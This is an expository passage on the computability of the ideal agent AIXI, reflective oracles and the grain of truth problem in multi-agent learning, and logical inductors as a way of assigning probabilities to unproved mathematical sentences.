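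To prove Σ1-hardness, Leike and Hutter build a universal mixture that gives weight 1/2 to a special environment and 1/8 to the ordinary mixture ξ. The special environment behaves like ξ until it emits a signal that encodes a program. After that, action A gives a reward of 1/2 forever. Action B gives a reward of 1 forever if the program halts, and otherwise the environment ends. The special environment therefore contributes 1/4 to the value of A, and either 1/2 or 0 to the value of B. These contributions differ by 1/4 in both cases, and the ordinary mixture can change the difference by at most 1/8, so the better action's value is higher by at least 1/8. Any policy that is ε-optimal for ε = 1/9 must therefore take B exactly when the program halts.

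For the iterative agent, the condition on B changes. B now gives a reward of 1 at each step t as long as the program halts on every input up to t, and the environment ends if the program doesn't halt on one of them. Since only futures that never end count, B has value 1 in the special environment if the program halts on every input and 0 otherwise. An ε-optimal agent would have to distinguish these two cases, which no limit procedure can do.

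This construction doesn't work for the recursive agent, which also counts the rewards it receives before the end. If the program first fails on the millionth input, B may be worth almost as much as if the program never failed.

Leike and Hutter's statement that AIXI is not limit-computable therefore applies to the iterative agent with an infinite future, on particular universal machines. Exactly optimal recursive AIXI is uncomputable on every machine, but its Σ1-hardness doesn't rule out limit computability, because the halting problem is both Σ1-hard and limit-computable. The bounds leave open whether this agent is limit-computable (in Δ2). Leike's example with ties doesn't settle this, because its agent knows it is in one specially built environment, whereas AIXI uses the whole mixture.

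Much of the difficulty comes from not knowing the environment. If an agent knows that it is in a particular computable environment that never ends, and its discounts are computable, its optimal policy is in Δ2 and an ε-optimal policy is computable. The ε-optimal policy is computable because the agent can ignore all rewards beyond some computable point, after which the discounts make them too small to matter.

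### Is limit computability the right test?

Leike and Hutter conclude that ε-optimal recursive AIXI meets their goal of a limit-computable perfect agent. Their premise is too strict as a necessary condition if it applies to the exact policy. In the example with ties, a policy that breaks ties in favour of A is not limit computable, yet always taking B after the signal earns just as much. Someone building an agent needs to approximate the ideal agent's rewards but doesn't need to reproduce its choices.

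The condition is also not sufficient. An anytime algorithm for ε-optimal AIXI eventually produces a good action for each situation, but on the machines used in the hardness proof, no program can compute how long to wait for it.

Even the policy reached in the limit may be a bad one. Leike describes "dogmatic" priors, which give so much weight to environments that punish any departure from a chosen policy that AIXI never departs from it. For any computable policy whose expected future rewards stay above some fixed positive amount, there is a universal machine on which AIXI follows that policy. In a task that pays 1 for each correctly predicted bit, AIXI could keep following a policy that predicts only every third bit correctly, which is worse than guessing at random. An anytime algorithm for AIXI with such a prior would converge to the same bad behaviour.

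Leike therefore also constructed a limit-computable agent that deliberately explores. In every computable environment, the average gap between the value of its policy and the best value still available tends to zero, provided the discounts don't make it look too far ahead. But an agent that explores everything will also try actions that do permanent damage, which can lower the best value still available. Once it is in a trap where every action is equally bad, any action counts as optimal.

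### Agents that model one another

AIXI is guaranteed to learn its environment only if its mixture includes that environment. The mixture generally doesn't include environments that contain a second AIXI, because AIXI's behaviour is harder to compute than the environments in the mixture. A version of this difficulty arises in game theory. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that Bayesian players in a repeated game come to play approximately a Nash equilibrium if each gives positive probability to what the others actually do. In such an equilibrium, no player can gain much by changing strategy alone. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class.

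If you believe that your opponent in a repeated prisoner's dilemma uses a strategy of the form "cooperate until step t or until the other player defects, then defect forever", your best strategy also has this form. But if the class of possible strategies also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, it may no longer contain your best response.

Reflective oracles, which Benya Fallenstein and colleagues described in 2015, make much larger classes possible. You can ask a reflective oracle whether a given randomised program outputs 1 with probability greater than p, even if the program itself consults the oracle. It must answer "yes" if the probability of a 1 is above p, and "no" if the probability of a 0 is above 1 − p. Otherwise it may answer at random.

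For example, a program can query the oracle about whether it will itself output 1 with probability greater than one half, then output 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". If the oracle answered "yes" less than half the time, the program would output 1 more than half the time, so the oracle should always have answered "yes". If it answered "yes" more than half the time, the program would output 1 less than half the time, so the oracle should always have answered "no". The only consistent option is for the oracle to answer "yes" with probability one half, which makes the program output 1 with probability one half.

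The same freedom solves the problem of ties. An agent choosing between actions A and B can ask the oracle about a program that outputs 1 with probability (1 + value of A − value of B)/2. This probability is above one half exactly when A is better. In a tie it equals one half, so the oracle may give either answer, and either action is optimal.

Leike proved that some reflective oracle is limit-computable. The procedure lists all questions and assigns approximate answers to the first k of them, as multiples of 2^(−k). It checks these answers by running the relevant programs for k steps. If it finds no contradiction, it moves on to k+1 questions, with finer answers that stay close to the old ones. If no such extension works, it goes back and revises earlier answers. Each level k has finitely many options, and at least one infinite path through the levels is consistent, so the procedure revises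 each level only finitely often. The answers therefore converge to those of a reflective oracle.

In 2016, Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein used this to give the first general solution to the grain of truth problem. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) extends their solution and gives more complete proofs. It also settles Kalai and Lehrer's original case of Bayesian players in a known repeated game, which the earlier paper did not handle entirely correctly.

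Their main theorem covers players who don't know the game. There are limit-computable strategies such that, in any computable game and for any ε > 0, the probability that a given player's strategy is an ε-best response tends to 1. A strategy is an ε-best response if the player could gain less than ε by switching to another, given how the others play. The strategies use Thompson sampling, in which the player draws an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then draws again. This makes the player explore more than AIXI does. As with Leike's exploring agent, the result concerns what a player can still gain from its current position, so it doesn't rule out irreversible mistakes along the way.

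*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser et al., 2025) uses reflective oracles for agents that predict their own actions as well as their percepts. Each hypothesis describes a whole universe, including the agent. Universes that contain similar agents have shorter descriptions and therefore more weight, so an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do.

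Suppose two copies of an agent play a single prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3/4 if both cooperate and 1/4 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If the agent takes its copy's action as fixed, defecting yields 1/4 more than cooperating, whatever the copy does. If it expects the copy to do the same as itself, it expects 3/4 from cooperating and only 1/4 from defecting.

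Meulemans and colleagues prove that such agents converge to what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is approximately optimal given its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its actions correlate with other agents' actions. Those beliefs may not match how similar the agents actually are, so this equilibrium can differ from the one in Wyeth and colleagues' theorem.

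### Programs that borrow from AIXI

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) concludes that algorithms that approach AIXI by brute force would need very rapidly growing amounts of computation for linear gains in intelligence, as measured by expected reward across all computable environments.

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) proposes an agent called AIQI that directly predicts the return, meaning the total reward over the next H steps, instead of predicting percepts and planning through them. It rounds returns down to a grid, so with ten levels a return of 0.37 becomes 0.3. But if the predictions come from a universal mixture like M, they are still only limit-computable, and actions can still tie for the highest expected return.

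Implemented versions of AIXI avoid these problems by considering far fewer environments. The best-known is Monte-Carlo AIXI, which Joel Veness and colleagues published in 2011. It replaces the mixture over all programs with a mixture over models that predict the next bit from a limited number of recent bits, and estimates the value of actions by sampling possible futures instead of examining all of them. They tested it on small games, including a simplified poker and a version of Pac-Man in which the agent sees only part of the maze.

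With more computing time, the program's choices get closer to the best ones for this smaller mixture, but they don't converge to AIXI's. For example, suppose a code shown once at the start opens a door a thousand steps later. If the models can't use observations from that far back, the program will never learn the connection.

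## Logical inductors and their limiting beliefs

M and AIXI represent uncertainty about future data, but they are defined as if the output of every program were already known. A real reasoner also has to guess the results of calculations it hasn't finished. Logical inductors assign probabilities to mathematical sentences and revise those probabilities as the calculations proceed.

### Betting on unproved sentences

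Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this kind of uncertainty. Suppose you don't know whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If it is, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, because a true statement of arithmetic follows from anything. A statement is at least as probable as any statement that implies it, so you would have to be as sure that the digit is a 7 as you are that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit isn't a 7, you would have to be equally sure of that, so either way you would already need to know the answer.

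*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaced this requirement with a weaker one about betting. On day n, the reasoner sets a price P_n(A) between 0 and 1 dollar for each sentence A, and it must buy and sell shares in A at that price. Each share pays 1 dollar if A is true. Meanwhile, a slow process lists theorems of a chosen theory. In the standard example, the theory is Peano arithmetic, a set of axioms for the whole numbers, and by day n the process has listed every theorem with a proof of at most n characters.

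A trader is a rule for deciding each day how many shares to buy or sell, given the prices so far. Its strategy for day n must be computable in polynomial time, that is, in at most p(n) steps for some fixed polynomial p. The trader's cash and shares have a value under each labelling of sentences as true or false that the theorems emitted so far don't rule out. The trader exploits the prices if, over all days, these values have a lower bound but no upper bound. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no such trader exploits.

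For example, if the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents, a trader could buy a share every day and gain 50 cents on each one bought after the proof appeared. Traders can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose "A or B" is a theorem but neither A nor B is provable. Ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents cost 5 dollars. Once the process has emitted "A or B", these shares are worth at least 10 dollars under every remaining labelling. If the prices stayed that low, a trader could repeat the purchase forever.

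### Computing the prices

The algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues sets prices by simulating the traders. It lists all polynomial-time traders by pairing every program with every polynomial time limit, and a program that runs over its limit makes no trade that day.

A "trading firm" combines these traders into one. Trader number k joins on day k. The firm runs a copy of it with each budget b = 1, 2, 3, ... dollars, shrinking any trade that could lose more than the budget. It then multiplies the copy's trades by 2^(−k−b), so all the copies together can lose at most 2 dollars. If some trader exploits the prices, one of its copies has a budget that never restricts its trades. Even after the scaling, that copy's gains have no upper limit, and the other copies can lose at most 2 dollars, so the firm exploits the prices too. It is therefore enough to find prices that the firm can't exploit.

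A "market maker" sets the prices each day after seeing the firm's strategy. It could raise the price of every sentence the firm wants to buy and lower the price of every sentence the firm wants to sell, keeping all prices between 0 and 1 dollar. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, this adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the firm buys only at 1 dollar and sells only at 0, so it can't gain anything, whichever sentences are true. The exact prices may not be fractions, so the market maker searches through fractions until it finds prices at which the firm would gain at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n. Over all days, these gains add up to at most 1 dollar.

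Brouwer's theorem applies only if trades change continuously with prices, so the definition of a trader requires this. Without this requirement, a trader could buy one share of the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents" when the price is below 50 cents and sell one at 50 cents or above, so it would trade at every price. As the price rises, a continuous trader has to reduce its purchases to zero before it starts to sell, so at some price it does neither. For a series of such sentences, one about each day, a logical inductor's prices converge to 50 cents.

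### Computable prices with an uncomputable limit

Each day's prices are computable, since the algorithm produces P_n(A) in finite time for any n and A. As n grows, P_n(A) converges to a limit, P_∞(A).

To see why, suppose the price of A fell below 40 cents infinitely often and rose above 60 cents infinitely often. A trader could buy one share each time the price was low and sell it when the price was high. To make its trades continuous, it would buy gradually as the price fell from 45 cents to 40, and sell gradually as the price rose from 55 cents to 60. Each round trip would earn at least 10 cents. The trader never holds more than one share, so it risks less than a dollar while its gains grow without limit. This would exploit the prices, so the swings must eventually stop. The same argument works for any two levels.

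P_∞ is therefore limit-computable, with the daily prices as the guesses. As with other convergent guesses at real numbers, the prices may not settle whether the limit is above a given threshold.

P_∞ also obeys the laws of probability. It gives theorems probability 1 and sentences the theory refutes probability 0, and the probabilities of A and "not A" sum to 1. If a theorem's price converged to 90 cents, a trader could wait until the proof had appeared and the price had nearly settled, then buy a share each day and gain about 10 cents on each.

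These properties imply that P_∞ isn't computable. A separator is a program that halts on every input program p, answering 1 if p outputs 1, 0 if p outputs 0, and either 1 or 0 otherwise. No separator exists, because a program could run the separator on its own code and output the opposite answer. But if P_∞ were computable, you could build a separator by estimating P_∞("p outputs 1") to within 1/4 and answering 1 if the estimate was above 1/2, and 0 otherwise. This would work because Peano arithmetic proves the sentence when p outputs 1 and refutes it when p outputs 0.

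Unlike M, P_∞ can't be approximated from below. As with normalised M, the probabilities of A and "not A" add up to 1, so approximating both from below would make P_∞ computable, which it isn't.

### How P_∞ outperforms Solomonoff's prior

You can use P_∞ to predict a sequence of bits by adding true-or-false symbols b₁, b₂, b₃, ... to the language, with no axioms about them. The probability of the string 011 is then P_∞("not b₁, and b₂, and b₃"). Garrabrant and colleagues proved that P_∞ dominates M, meaning that for some constant C > 0, P_∞(x) is at least C · M(x) for every string x. Otherwise a trader could buy shares in strings priced far below the running total for M. Those shares would cost much less than their average payout under M, so on some sequence they would pay many times their cost, and no theorem could rule that sequence out.

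The reverse is false, because P_∞ gives positive probability to a set of sequences to which M gives none. A sequence is separating if, for every i, its i-th bit is 1 when program i outputs 1, and 0 when it outputs 0. You can list these constraints by running all the programs and waiting for outputs. They are consistent with Peano arithmetic, which has no axioms about the symbols for the sequence's bits. A logical inductor gives positive probability to all the sentences in such a list being true together. If the probability that the first n constraints all hold fell towards 0 as n grew, traders could buy ever larger numbers of shares for a bounded sum, and all of those shares could still pay out.

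Suppose M gave the separating sequences a total probability of 5%. For some large enough k, the k-bit strings that begin a separating sequence have a total probability of at most 6%. There are finitely many of these strings, so you can write them into a program. To answer a question about program i, this program takes continuations of the strings long enough to include the i-th bit and approximates M from below until it has found a total of 4%. It then gives whichever value of the i-th bit accounts for more of that total, and therefore for at least 2%. If this answer were wrong, at least 2% would belong to sequences that aren't separating. That would leave at most 4% for the separating sequences, but we assumed they have 5%. The program would therefore compute a separating sequence, which no program can do. The same argument works for any positive probability in place of 5%.

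Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) state this result for completions of Peano arithmetic in their abridged account, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*. A completion is a consistent theory that includes the axioms and settles every sentence. Each completion yields a separating sequence, since for every i it contains either "program i outputs 1" or its negation. M must therefore give the set of completions probability 0 as well, while P_∞ gives it positive probability.

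This is why you can't get a good reasoner about arithmetic by encoding sentences as bits and conditioning M on one axiom after another. The probability of all the axioms so far would tend to 0, and the conditional probabilities might then misbehave. It is also an example of Sterkenburg's point that M isn't universal among limit-computable predictors. However, the comparison is of M with P_∞, not with the prices on any particular day.

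### Why the limit is not arithmetical truth

If Peano arithmetic neither proves nor refutes a sentence, P_∞ gives the sentence a probability strictly between 0 and 1. If the price of such a sentence fell towards 0, a trader could buy one share below 1/2 dollar, another below 1/4, another below 1/8, and so on, spending at most 1 dollar in total on an ever-growing number of shares. Since no theorem would ever rule the sentence out, some labelling would always make every share pay 1 dollar. Selling shares in the same way stops the price from approaching 1.

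One such sentence is "Peano arithmetic is consistent", which is true but to which P_∞ assigns probability less than 1. Similarly, if a program never halts but Peano arithmetic can't prove this, P_∞ assigns a positive probability to its halting. The procedure that guesses "does not halt" until the program stops does better, because its guesses settle on the right answer for every program.

A logical inductor's prices do approach 0 or 1 on versions of these sentences bounded by f(n), where n is the day and f is any computable function, however fast it grows. The price on day n of "no proof of a contradiction in Peano arithmetic has f(n) or fewer symbols" tends to 1. For a program that never halts, the price of "it halts within f(n) steps" tends to 0.

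One could instead require certainty about every true Π1 sentence in the limit, and the logician Haim Gaifman proposed a requirement of this kind in 1964. If a program never halts, for example, Peano arithmetic proves for each k that it is still running after k steps, so a reasoner that sees more and more of these proofs could become sure that it never halts. However, MIRI's *New report* (2014) summarises a 2013 proof by Will Sawin and Abram Demski that a computable sequence of probabilities that converges on believing all true Π1 sentences, and meets some plausible coherence conditions, must give arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short true Π2 sentences.

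A self-referential sentence shows how this happens. Suppose the guesses Q₁, Q₂, Q₃, ... are computable and converge to coherent probabilities Q that give every true Π1 ("for all") sentence probability 1. Then Q also gives every true Σ2 ("there exists, for all") sentence probability 1, because each one follows from a true Π1 sentence about a particular example.

Let S be the Π2 sentence "for every k > 0 there is an m > k with Q_m(S) < 1/k". If S were false, its negation would be a true Σ2 sentence, so Q(S) would be 0. But there would also be some k for which all the guesses Q_m(S) after stage k were at least 1/k, so they couldn't converge to 0. S must therefore be true, and the guesses keep falling below every positive level. Since they converge, Q(S) = 0, so the reasoner ends up certain that a true sentence is false.

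This rules out any computable approximation to a prior that Marcus Hutter and three colleagues proposed in 2013. Their prior is coherent and becomes certain of universal claims in the way Gaifman wanted, but it is also meant to give every consistent sentence a positive probability. If computable guesses converged to it, it would have to give S probability 0, although S is true and therefore consistent. So the prior fails the test of whether an anytime algorithm can converge to it, which Leike and Hutter later applied to AIXI. Logical inductors pass because they remain uncertain about some true Π1 sentences.

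### How long belief takes

Even for provable sentences, there is no computable bound on how long a logical inductor takes to become confident. Suppose there were a computable function f such that, for every theorem A and every ε > 0, the price P_n(A) was above 1 − ε on every day n after day f(A,ε). Then you could decide whether any sentence A is provable by running two searches in parallel:

- Search for a proof of A. If you find one, answer "provable".
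- Search for whole numbers b and n such that n is greater than f(A,1/b) but P_n(A) is at most 1 − 1/b. If you find them, answer "not provable".

If A is provable, the first search succeeds. The second can't, because f guarantees that the price of a theorem is never below 1 − 1/b after day f(A,1/b). If A isn't provable, the first search never succeeds. But P_∞(A) is then less than 1, so for a large enough b, the price eventually stays below 1 − 1/b. It is therefore below 1 − 1/b on some day after f(A,1/b), and the second search succeeds. The procedure would thus decide whether any given sentence is provable in Peano arithmetic. This is impossible, because you could then solve the halting problem by checking whether "p halts" is provable. A logical inductor therefore has no computable modulus of convergence, even for theorems alone.

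A particular logical inductor can still become confident about a particular theorem quickly. But the definition doesn't guarantee this, because you can change the prices on any finite number of days and still have a logical inductor. For example, you could set every price to 0 for the first million days.

The proof turns a trader that exploits one version of the prices into a trader that exploits the other. The new trader's program contains the original prices for the altered days and uses them instead of the actual ones to decide what to trade. After the last altered day, both traders make the same trades at the same prices. Their total worth therefore differs by at most a fixed amount, so if one has unlimited gains and limited losses, so does the other.

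Garrabrant and colleagues emphasize "learning in a timely manner" more. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but Peano arithmetic can't prove this for all inputs at once. For each n, running the program yields a proof in Peano arithmetic of the sentence "the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n", but this might take until day 10^n. Yet a logical inductor's price for the n-th sentence on day n tends to 1. Otherwise a trader could keep buying these sentences at a discount, waiting for each proof before risking more money. The day-n prices of the three sentences "it outputs 0", "it outputs 1" and "it outputs 2" on input n also tend to a total of 1 dollar, long before anyone knows which is true.

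This improves on merely having the right limit. A procedure that gives every sentence probability 0 until it finds a proof, and 1 afterwards, also eventually becomes certain of every theorem, but it never predicts a theorem before proving it.

The same holds for patterns that are only statistical. An example is the sequence of sentences "the Ack(n,n)th digit of π is a 7", where Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that Ack(4,4) is far too large to write out. If about a tenth of these digits are 7s, and no efficient method, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out a group of them with a different proportion, then the price of the n-th sentence on day n tends to 10 cents. If it kept falling below 9 cents, a trader could profit by buying at those times, since about one share in ten pays a dollar. Each sentence's price later moves to $0 or $1, once there has been enough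 time to calculate the digit.

"Timely" refers to how early the price is right compared with the proof, once the logical inductor has learned the pattern. It sets no limit on how long the learning takes. If every price is 0 for the first million days, the prices of the π sentences can't approach 10 cents until after that.

Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as impractical, and leave open how the computing time spent on each day's prices affects the number of days needed. Restricting the traders to those that run within a tighter limit, such as linear time, can reduce the time needed to compute the prices, but the prices then need to reflect only the patterns that those simpler traders can exploit.
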